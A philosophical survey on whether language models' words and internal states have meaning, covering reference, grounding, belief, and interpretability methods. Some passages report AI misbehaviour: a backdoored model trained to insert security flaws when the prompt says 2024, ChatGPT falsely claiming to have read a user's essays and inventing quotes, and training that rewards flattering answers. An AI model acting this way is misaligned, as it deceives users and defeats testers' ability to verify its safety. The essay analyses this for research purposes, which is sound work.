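In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's sentences do not have even their usual English meaning.

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models do not have suitable intentions.
3. So the words that language models produce have no meaning.

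Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise mainly with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say that her remark is false. If so, her intention decides which kind of bat the remark is about, even though another interpretation would be more sensible. They think the speaker's intention also decides the meaning of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They hold that if a model produces these sentences, there is no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

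They extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous. Any sound or mark could have meant something else, and conventions differ from place to place. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, but in Canada it means footwear. A speaker has to attach her words to one set of conventions, and her intentions do this even if she never thinks about conventions. Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the sports equipment, and if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she intends to talk about the animal.

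Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models lack such intentions. They say a model has a single vector for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about. Engineers can train the same sort of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. And because engineers train a model to predict tokens, any beliefs it had would be about tokens.

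The claim about a single vector is mistaken, at least for the networks behind today's chatbots. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, but the network then alters the vector to fit the surrounding words. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) gives the example of "racket". Training pushes the vectors for some occurrences towards "tennis" and "serve", and others towards "din" and "banging", because this improves predictions. So different internal states lead a model to write "bat" in a story about a cave and in a report of a cricket match, which is at least something like having Sita's two concepts.

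Any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, but so does any set of neurons. A neuron deep in Sita's brain receives only pulses, and nothing in the pulses marks them as coming from an ear or an eye. If Sita has concepts anyway, then having many possible interpretations can't by itself prevent a model from having them. The point about training also proves too much, because natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, yet most of what people believe and want has nothing to do with reproduction.

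Logical words raise the same issue. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggested that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning, which a model could learn from text alone. Perhaps a model means *and* by "and" if it treats "A and B" as following from A together with B, and treats A and B as each following from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, and that "and" expresses conjunction only when it joins things that are true or false. They are right, though the same is true of people's use of "and". Whether a model means anything by "and" therefore depends on whether its other words mean anything.

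If a language model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem clear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote them. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, we take "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant, and we may even learn something from it. They call the meaning we supply *ersatz meaning* and insist that there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer.

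### Saying "rats" instead of "cats"

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack the intentions in question, but reject the premise that words need those intentions to have meaning. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "rats". She loses the point because what she said was false. The word "rats" still means rats, even though she did not intend to use it. In another of their examples, a doctor texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", having meant to send the message to his child. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the message, and it would be odd to tell her that it meant nothing.

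Stone and Stojnić explain such slips with a standard psychological account of speech. A speaker's idea of a cat activates the word "cat" in her memory, and some of the activation spreads to related words. Normally "cat" is the most active and she says it, but occasionally another word is more active and she says that instead. Which word she has spoken therefore depends on which item in memory produced the sound, not on which word she wanted to say. The word's meaning comes from the history and conventions of the language. They think a trained network selects words in a broadly similar way and that its words keep their meanings for the same reason. Similarly, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

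When Sita made her remark about the bat, she intended to talk about the animal, and her memory also supplied the word for the animal, so her case doesn't show whether the intention or the word determines what the remark is about. The quiz contestant's intention doesn't match her word, and the word determines what her sentence is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant has other suitable intentions, such as to speak English, but they would then be giving up the claim that her intentions must determine which of the two animals her sentence is about.

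Pronouns are a harder case. Stone and Stojnić hold that rules of language, not intentions, determine what "she" refers to. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find it wrong, as if the writer had called Reagan "her", even though the writer obviously meant Thatcher. If intentions determined the reference, the sentence should sound fine. This is good evidence that rules sometimes override intentions, but there may not be a rule for every case. If no rule determines who owned the red glasses, a model's sentence about them may be indeterminate on that point, but it would still mean that someone wore red glasses.

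### Ants, aardvarks and Giuseppe Peano

An earlier defence of the view that models' words refer relied on where the words came from. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks mean nothing. But if a logic student called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message, he says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Gödel proved this. Even if Luke knows nothing about Peano except what he read in one mistaken article, his word "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

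The usual worry about language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, and nobody could work out from strings alone what the symbols stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories that connect them to things in the world, whether or not the model has access to those histories. They leave open whether a model belongs to our linguistic community as Luke does. Membership may require some intention to use words as others do, but they warn against demanding more of a model than of a small child, who has no clear idea of a linguistic community.

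Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example of Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to her pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Kripke concluded that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the earlier speakers used it for. However, the example shows only that deciding to start a new use can break the connection with the old one, not that someone who makes no such decision needs a further intention to keep the connection. A model that learned "Napoleon" from history books has presumably not decided to use it for something new.

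Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* explains reference without appealing to intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the view, a system's name refers to the main causal source of the information it associates with that name. They object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if the main source of a model's information under that name is a famous boxer, the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This would be a serious problem if a model combined everything it had read about people called Muhammad, but it can use context to distinguish them, as it does with the two kinds of racket.

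Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would be identical to one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to patterns and not to meaning. But it is difficult to change the meanings and keep the patterns. If "cat" meant *cherry* and nothing else changed, people would write that cats grow on trees. We could change the other words to compensate, as in the interpretation that makes "Ann" refer to Bob, but then every sentence would keep its truth condition and a human learner could not detect the change either. Or we could change the world to match, as on Putnam's planet, where people with brains like ours use "water" for a different liquid, but nobody infers that those people's words are meaningless.

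Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference but thinks that a history is not enough to explain how they use it. Someone who refers to Paris can also tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about the city. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile, and thinks that training turns the traces this profile leaves in human writing into numerical relations within the network. This is a reasonable account of what it takes to use a name well, but Luke can do very little of it with "Peano" and still says something false about Peano.

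### What the training selects

A model's words might have meaning through inherited reference while its internal states have none. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss both the words and the states. They start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. If someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, each definition leads only to more symbols, and he never finds out what any of them stands for. A network that has only processed text seems to be in the same position.

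In a later account of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, and it must have been useful in the past because it did so. A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, since people who have dealt with uranium write about uranium. The second condition is close to Millikan's account of the frog. When engineers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, training preserves the states that help it get the facts right, and whether an answer is right depends on how the world is. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that the relation between representations and things in the world is the one that matters.

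On their account, it is also hard to decide whether the frog detects flies or small dark moving things. People's ratings favour both true answers and answers the raters *think* are true, which are usually the same. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which raters often preferred a convincing answer that supported a user's mistake to one that corrected it. So the training may have selected states that carry information either about uranium or about people's opinions of it.

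Children also learn largely by pleasing adults, so this difficulty is not unique to models. But a child who wrongly believes that hot stoves are safe to touch will eventually touch one and discover the mistake. A model gets a comparable check if its training tests its answers against something other than opinion, for example by running the computer programs it writes. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pictures and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to represent the world. A language model does not gain this ability just by passing instructions to a separate robot controller. They attach more significance to the fact that engineers now train some robots on images, language and movements together, so that training preserves internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

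### What a typed conversation leaves out

Davidson thought it was a mistake to judge a machine by its text alone. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a questioner exchange typed messages with a machine and a person, and that we credit the machine with thought if she can't tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson objected that typed answers may show that the machine can put English words together, but the questioner can't tell from them whether it means anything by those words. She also needs to see how its use of the words is connected with things around it, just as Karl's interpreter needs to see that he says "Es regnet" when it is raining. Davidson would therefore have let her watch the machine among the objects it was supposed to be talking about.

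When we understand a letter from a stranger, we assume that the writer has lived an ordinary life. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case where we can't assume this. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen for sending and receiving text. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy is talking about the world outside, although he has never seen it. His messages alone may not prove this, but someone who also knew where he learned his words would have much more evidence. We have similar evidence about a language model, because we know a good deal about its training.

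In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) discussed an early version of ChatGPT and used Quine's "gavagai" example to argue that fluent English does not show that a machine has the same concepts as we do. They say we can trust a friend's words further because her body and experiences are similar to ours. Quine, however, thought that a friend's word "rabbit" was open to the same reinterpretations as anyone else's. The practical worry about machines is different. Rane and colleagues mention a program that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of pictures of wolves. A picture of a snowy field without a wolf would expose that mistake, but no picture could show whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

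An interpreter would have more to work with if a model had a camera and a robot arm. Suppose someone asks it for a cup. It says "The cup is behind the box", moves the box and picks up the cup. The next day somebody covers the camera and moves the cup to the sink. If the robot says the same thing and moves the box again, the interpreter can explain this by supposing that it falsely believes the cup is still there. She would have much the same evidence as she had with Karl, because she can see what prompts the robot's words and whether its actions fit them. A model without a body can provide some of this evidence if it uses software. For example, it may report that a file is missing and then create it.

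Two difficulties would remain. Davidson's interpreter begins with sentences that the speaker holds true, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may accept a claim from one person and the opposite claim from another. We deal with human flatterers by paying more attention to what they do than to what they say, and we could do the same here. It is also unclear what we would be interpreting. With people, we can usually assume that one body has one speaker, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system may consist of several models, a memory and various tools, and ask which of these has the content.

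### Answering for what one says

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no amount of evidence about what a model can do would settle whether it takes part in language as people do. He draws on Wittgenstein's idea that words have meaning within shared practices, or "language games", and on Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge. When a person talks with a model, he argues, only the person can enforce standards of correctness, only people are responsible for what follows, and the output counts for something only if people use it. A speaker holds a position in a practice where others can challenge and penalise her. Because this position is not an ability, a model gets no closer to holding it by becoming more capable. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

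Some of the things people do with words plausibly depend on the speaker being accountable. A witness who swears to something false can go to prison, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a model. It is less plausible that meaning depends on accountability. Fenoglio holds that tokens have no meaning of their own and acquire it when people interpret and assess them. But an unread diary is still about what happened to its author. Fenoglio could reply that the author learned to write among people who corrected her. In that case a history of correction is enough, and a model's words come from the same history. The model is also corrected a great deal in training, though it never corrects anybody in return unless asked.

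Fenoglio says that the arguments about rule-following establish that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is subject to norms. Kripke's sceptic has to rule out dispositions and irreducible states to reach a conclusion like this, and he does not succeed. Even Kripke's sceptical solution may not exclude language models. It lets us say that a grocer means addition when we are prepared to rely on his sums, and many people now rely on a chatbot's. Fenoglio could answer that we rely on the chatbot as we rely on a thermometer, without holding it to any norm. This seems a fair description of how most people treat chatbots, but it implies that the grocer counts as a speaker, and the chatbot as an instrument, because of our attitude to the grocer rather than anything he does with numbers.

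### Whether a model believes what it writes

Stone and Stojnić examine a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT told her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written, but it had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call its statements false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the statements are false only on the meaning we give them. Even if the statements were meaningful and false, ChatGPT did not *lie* to Guinzburg unless it had some belief about whether it had read her work.

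According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) holds that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe and want things. Cappelen and Dever argue that people make sense of chatbots by crediting them with such attitudes, and do so reliably enough that philosophers should hesitate to overrule them. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's intentions would consist in. They add that its training scores pieces of text, not the propositions the text expresses. Training might, for instance, favour answers that begin with "Yes", whatever comes next.

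That describes how engineers shape a model, which may not tell us what the finished model is like. It would be better to look at how consistent its answers are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model may answer the same question in contradictory ways because it chooses its tokens partly at random. If it names a different city each time we ask where a minor poet was born, we have no reason to credit it with any belief about the poet. The same would be true of a person who was guessing, but her guesses would still be meaningful sentences. So inconsistent answers count against particular beliefs. A model that consistently gives Madrid as the capital of Spain, and uses that answer to plan a trip, has at least some of what we look for in a believer.

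In "Propositional Interpretability in AI" (2025), David Chalmers proposes a research project to interpret the mechanisms and behaviour of AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, since this is the main way we explain what people do. His central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a program that records all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change. A log of Guinzburg's conversation might have shown whether anything in ChatGPT registered that the essays were missing while it was praising them.

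Such a log would need to be in a language that people can read. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may represent features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but correspond to no human concept. Stich had the same worry about scientists of the distant future, whose beliefs could not be expressed in any of our sentences. An entry such as "believes that the page did not load" might then be only the closest English description of the model's state, and two logs with different entries might be equally close to that state.

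## Can tests and inspection settle what a neural network represents?

A log of a language model's beliefs would tell us little if a completely different log fitted the model equally well. Philosophers had to invent rival interpretations such as quus and rabbit stages, but researchers who study neural networks come across rival accounts in practice. Sometimes nobody has yet run the test that would distinguish the accounts, or the standard for a good account is so lax that bad ones also meet it. In other cases, there may be no fact about which account is right. Content is indeterminate only if there is no such fact, though missing evidence and lax standards can easily give the same impression.

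### Sums longer than any in training

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) turn Kripke's example into a test. A model sees only finitely many sums in training. If it has learned to add, it should also add longer numbers correctly, because the rule stays the same. They trained small language models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. With one model, they also tried markers that showed each digit's column but not how to carry.

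| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | Correct with one or two more digits | Correct with three or four more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

They also tested ten existing models on 214 pairs of school word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply it to a second problem, about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems right when they solved them directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

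Qwen3-32B sometimes found the right formula but did not apply it correctly. It wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems and got 181 of those right with ordinary numbers. In the hardest condition, which changed only the size and precision of the numbers, it got 90 right.

In another test, the prompt set out a method for adding one column at a time and asked for every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. But only 24 of the 90 correct answers came with correct steps, so the model often reached the right answer without properly following the method.

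These results do not bear directly on Kripke's argument. A model that never made a mistake would still fit some function like quus, and a model that fails on long numbers may simply be bad at adding. Most people would fail to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads. Barman and colleagues reply that a shortage of memory should make performance decline gradually, whereas their models' accuracy collapsed just beyond the lengths used in training. This suggests that the models had learned something narrower than addition, though Barman and colleagues admit that longer numbers also test whether a model can represent long numerals at all. Their models had no calculator, and none is among the strongest of 2026.

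Barman and colleagues also ask how anyone could know that a model is disposed to add rather than quadd. That is a question about evidence. Once training ends, a network's internal numbers are fixed, so there is a fact about how probable each answer is to any sum that fits into its input, whether or not anyone tries it. It is harder to say which of those answers are mistakes.

### What nobody has tested yet

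The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from Kripke's argument and Goodman's example of grue. He argues that "interpretability" and "alignment" (making AI systems act as people intend) are "fool's errands". Suppose a model has behaved well in every test. Its behaviour fits a function that always produces good behaviour, but it also fits infinitely many functions that do so only until some later date or untested condition. Arvan infers that no amount of testing can establish which function the model has learned. He adds that misbehaviour is always more probable than good behaviour, because the bad functions vastly outnumber the good ones.

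Tests can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions they don't cover. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have thought it safe. But there was still a fact about what the model would do with 2024 prompts, and Hubinger and colleagues knew it because they had trained the model to do it.

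Arvan's claim about probability does not follow. There are infinitely many hypotheses on which aspirin will become poisonous at some future time, and this gives nobody a reason to expect it. The probability of a hypothesis depends on more than how many others resemble it. A network that changes its behaviour on a certain date needs some part that responds to the date, and something in its training must have produced that part. Arvan could answer that we learn about a network's parts only by making more observations, which again fit many hypotheses. This is true of bridges and other people too. It raises the general problem of induction and gives no special reason to expect the worst of neural networks, although their complexity makes them harder to check.

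Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares engineers to Quine's linguist, since they may not realise that an image classifier applies "wolf" to snow. He concludes that the hope of fully explaining such systems is undoubtedly vain. But his example does not support much pessimism, because a technique called LIME can reveal that the classifier was responding to the snow. LIME estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer.

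### Matching a network to an algorithm

Inspection promises more than testing, because researchers can read every number inside a network. But finding information there does not show what the network does with it. After Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B some extra training, a simple program could read the last digit of a sum from the model's internal numbers 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7%. Yet the model still failed almost completely on sums with three or four more digits than the sums it had trained on. Researchers therefore often change the internal numbers and see what happens.

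Suppose a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and continues with "Juana". It may be using a simple algorithm that works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named and outputs the other name. To check this, researchers look for internal numbers that record the giver's position. They run the model on a different sentence, in which the first person named is the giver, and copy those numbers into the run about the mango. If the numbers do record the giver's position, the model should treat Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi". The algorithm passes the test if it predicts the model's answers after many such swaps.

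The relevant numbers may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping that converts the network's internal numbers into a new list, in which a few entries are supposed to record the giver's position. They usually allow only linear mappings, which make each new entry a weighted sum of the old numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, provided that the network meets a few conditions, such as never losing information about its input along the way.

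If every internal state still contains all the information about the sentence, a complicated mapping can compute the giver's position itself and then pick an internal state that will lead to the desired answer. The researchers then credit the network with a computation that the mapping performs. Putnam's match between a stone and a lamp was similarly easy to construct, but it failed when tested on what would have happened with different inputs, a test these mappings can pass.

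Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network can already do the task, but their experiments included networks that could not. The experiments used sentences like the one about the mango and a family of small language models called Pythia. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm perfectly fitted networks with random internal numbers, which had learned nothing. It also fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, although that model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only when training was complete.

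This shows that the method is too permissive without a limit on the mappings. It leaves open whether there is a fact about which algorithm a network uses, just as a tape measure that stretches to fit any table leaves open whether tables have a length. Sutter and colleagues also exposed some of the bad mappings by training them on sentences with one set of names and testing them on sentences with different names, where they failed.

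A simple remedy would be to allow only linear mappings, but networks may not always store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some small networks do not, although it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. Neuroscientists often use linear mappings from brains to models, but some consider them too permissive and others too restrictive. Lewis would have favoured eligible properties here, but someone would still have to say which properties of a network are eligible.

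### Six neurons and 45,000 explanations

Many explanations may meet the same fixed standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute exclusive or. It had two layers of three neurons between input and output, so they could check every possibility. One way to compute exclusive or is to check whether at least one input is true and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

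Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where the swapping test would confirm them. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons.

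Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. When they increased the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network learned several logic gates at once, at least up to four, so a model that does many tasks may have fewer rival explanations. But they also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

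The researchers knew everything about the tiny network, so missing evidence can't be the problem. Some of the rivalry comes from testing whether each circuit could do the job alone. Passing that test does not make the 85 circuits rival accounts of the complete network. Similarly, a table with five legs may be able to stand on several different sets of three, but when all five legs are on the floor, there is no fact about which set is really holding it up. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, on which an explanation must also justify leaving out the other parts. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since it did not single one out in their experiments.

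In other cases there may be no fact to find. Whether a neuron is an AND gate or an OR gate may depend on whether we count a medium output as true, and perhaps nothing makes either choice right, as with the circuit that had three voltage ranges. Yet we still know exactly what the neuron does and how changing its output would affect the network's answer. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

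Disagreement about which steps a network carries out is also different from disagreement about what its states represent. Even if we knew that a neuron was an AND gate, we would not know whether its inputs stood for open windows or unpaid bills. That may depend on how people trained the network and what they use it for, which we cannot learn by inspecting the neurons.

### Dictionaries of features

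In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for units that are easier to interpret. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each internal state of the model as a mixture of a few *features* from a list of thousands. One feature might be active whenever the text contains a percentage sign.

Some researchers hoped such a dictionary would list the features the model really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training dictionaries for the same model on the same data, changing only their random starting values. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. For the smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even when they compared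 nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features seemed meaningful, including one that picked out abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's states rather than a complete list of the features it "truly" uses. Some other types of dictionary agreed with each other more often, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on the type used.

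Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2, an early language model, and found that some features kept reappearing across dictionaries. Removing these features from the description of a state damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many features that hardly ever reappeared. Although the rare features differed from one dictionary to the next, together they covered much the same region of the space of possible states.

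Two surveyors could differ in this way if one measured how far each tree in a field is to the north and east, and the other measured how far it is to the north-east and south-east. They would use different directions but agree about where the trees are. There is no fact about which directions are right, and the surveyors don't need one. Davidson would have expected this, since he thought the facts are whatever stays the same across all acceptable interpretations.

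Being easy to label is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which dictionaries for networks with random internal numbers still received plausible labels. Researchers might also use the model's own reports, since Gurnee and colleagues claimed in July 2026 that a language model can put some of its internal states into words. Researchers can check such a report by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes to match. If it does, the report depends on the state, but someone still has to interpret the words, as a translator has to interpret a speaker's remarks about what she means.

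### Translating between networks

If different networks represented things in unrelated ways, it would be hard to believe that their states shared any content. Fodor and Lepore raised a version of this problem for Churchland, who treated thoughts as points in a space with a dimension for each neuron. Two people have different neurons, so it is unclear how a point in one person's space could correspond to a point in another's. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing the distances between points. If red is closer to orange than to blue in two networks, they are alike in that respect, however many neurons each has. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks of different sizes to classify colours presented in different codes, and found that the distances corresponded closely.

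Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks become more alike in this way as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of this apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Larger networks get higher similarity scores even when they are unrelated, partly because researchers tend to report the best match between any two layers, and larger networks have more layers to compare.

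To estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that a picture of a tiger might go with the caption for a bus. After this correction, the trend towards similarity in the overall arrangement of points largely disappeared. Different networks still had the same items as close neighbours, but the distances between those items did not match.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and translated between embedding models. Such a model turns a passage of text into a single vector, which search engines can use to find similar passages. Two models generally give the same passage quite different vectors. Jha and colleagues trained a translation program on a million vectors from each of two models, using different passages for each so that the data contained no matching pairs. The training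 required translations to resemble genuine vectors of the other model, return to roughly the original vector when translated back, and preserve the relations between vectors.

They then tested the program on new passages from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. For each translated vector, they checked whether the other model's vector for the same passage was the closest of about 8,000. It was for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the models. Medical records were harder, and for one pair of models the figure fell to 1%. Training was also unreliable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

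This looks like successful radical translation, and the program had even less evidence than Quine's linguist, who could at least see the rabbit. The program can succeed because the points form an irregular pattern. On a map of France without names, we could probably work out which dot was Paris from its distances to the others. If there were only four towns, at the corners of a perfect square, we could match the dots to the towns in several equally good ways. The result is evidence against the suspicion that a network's internal structure fits almost any interpretation equally well.

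Jha and colleagues' program for translating between models' vectors does not refute Quine, who never denied that a translator could find *one* good translation. The program matches whole passages, and Quine came to accept that "Gavagai" translates quite firmly as "There's a rabbit". If it is indeterminate whether the English word refers to rabbits or rabbit stages, two models that learned from English will share that indeterminacy, and a perfect translation between them will preserve it. Jha and colleagues also had a standard of correctness that Quine's linguist lacks, because they could give both models the same passage and see whether the vectors matched.

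Researchers could better test Quine's claim about sentences by looking for a *second* translation program that meets all the same requirements but matches the passages differently. Jha and colleagues were only trying to find one that worked. If other researchers searched hard for a second program and kept failing, it would be harder to believe that human languages allow rival translations, since an interpreter of human speech can also use what the speakers see and do.
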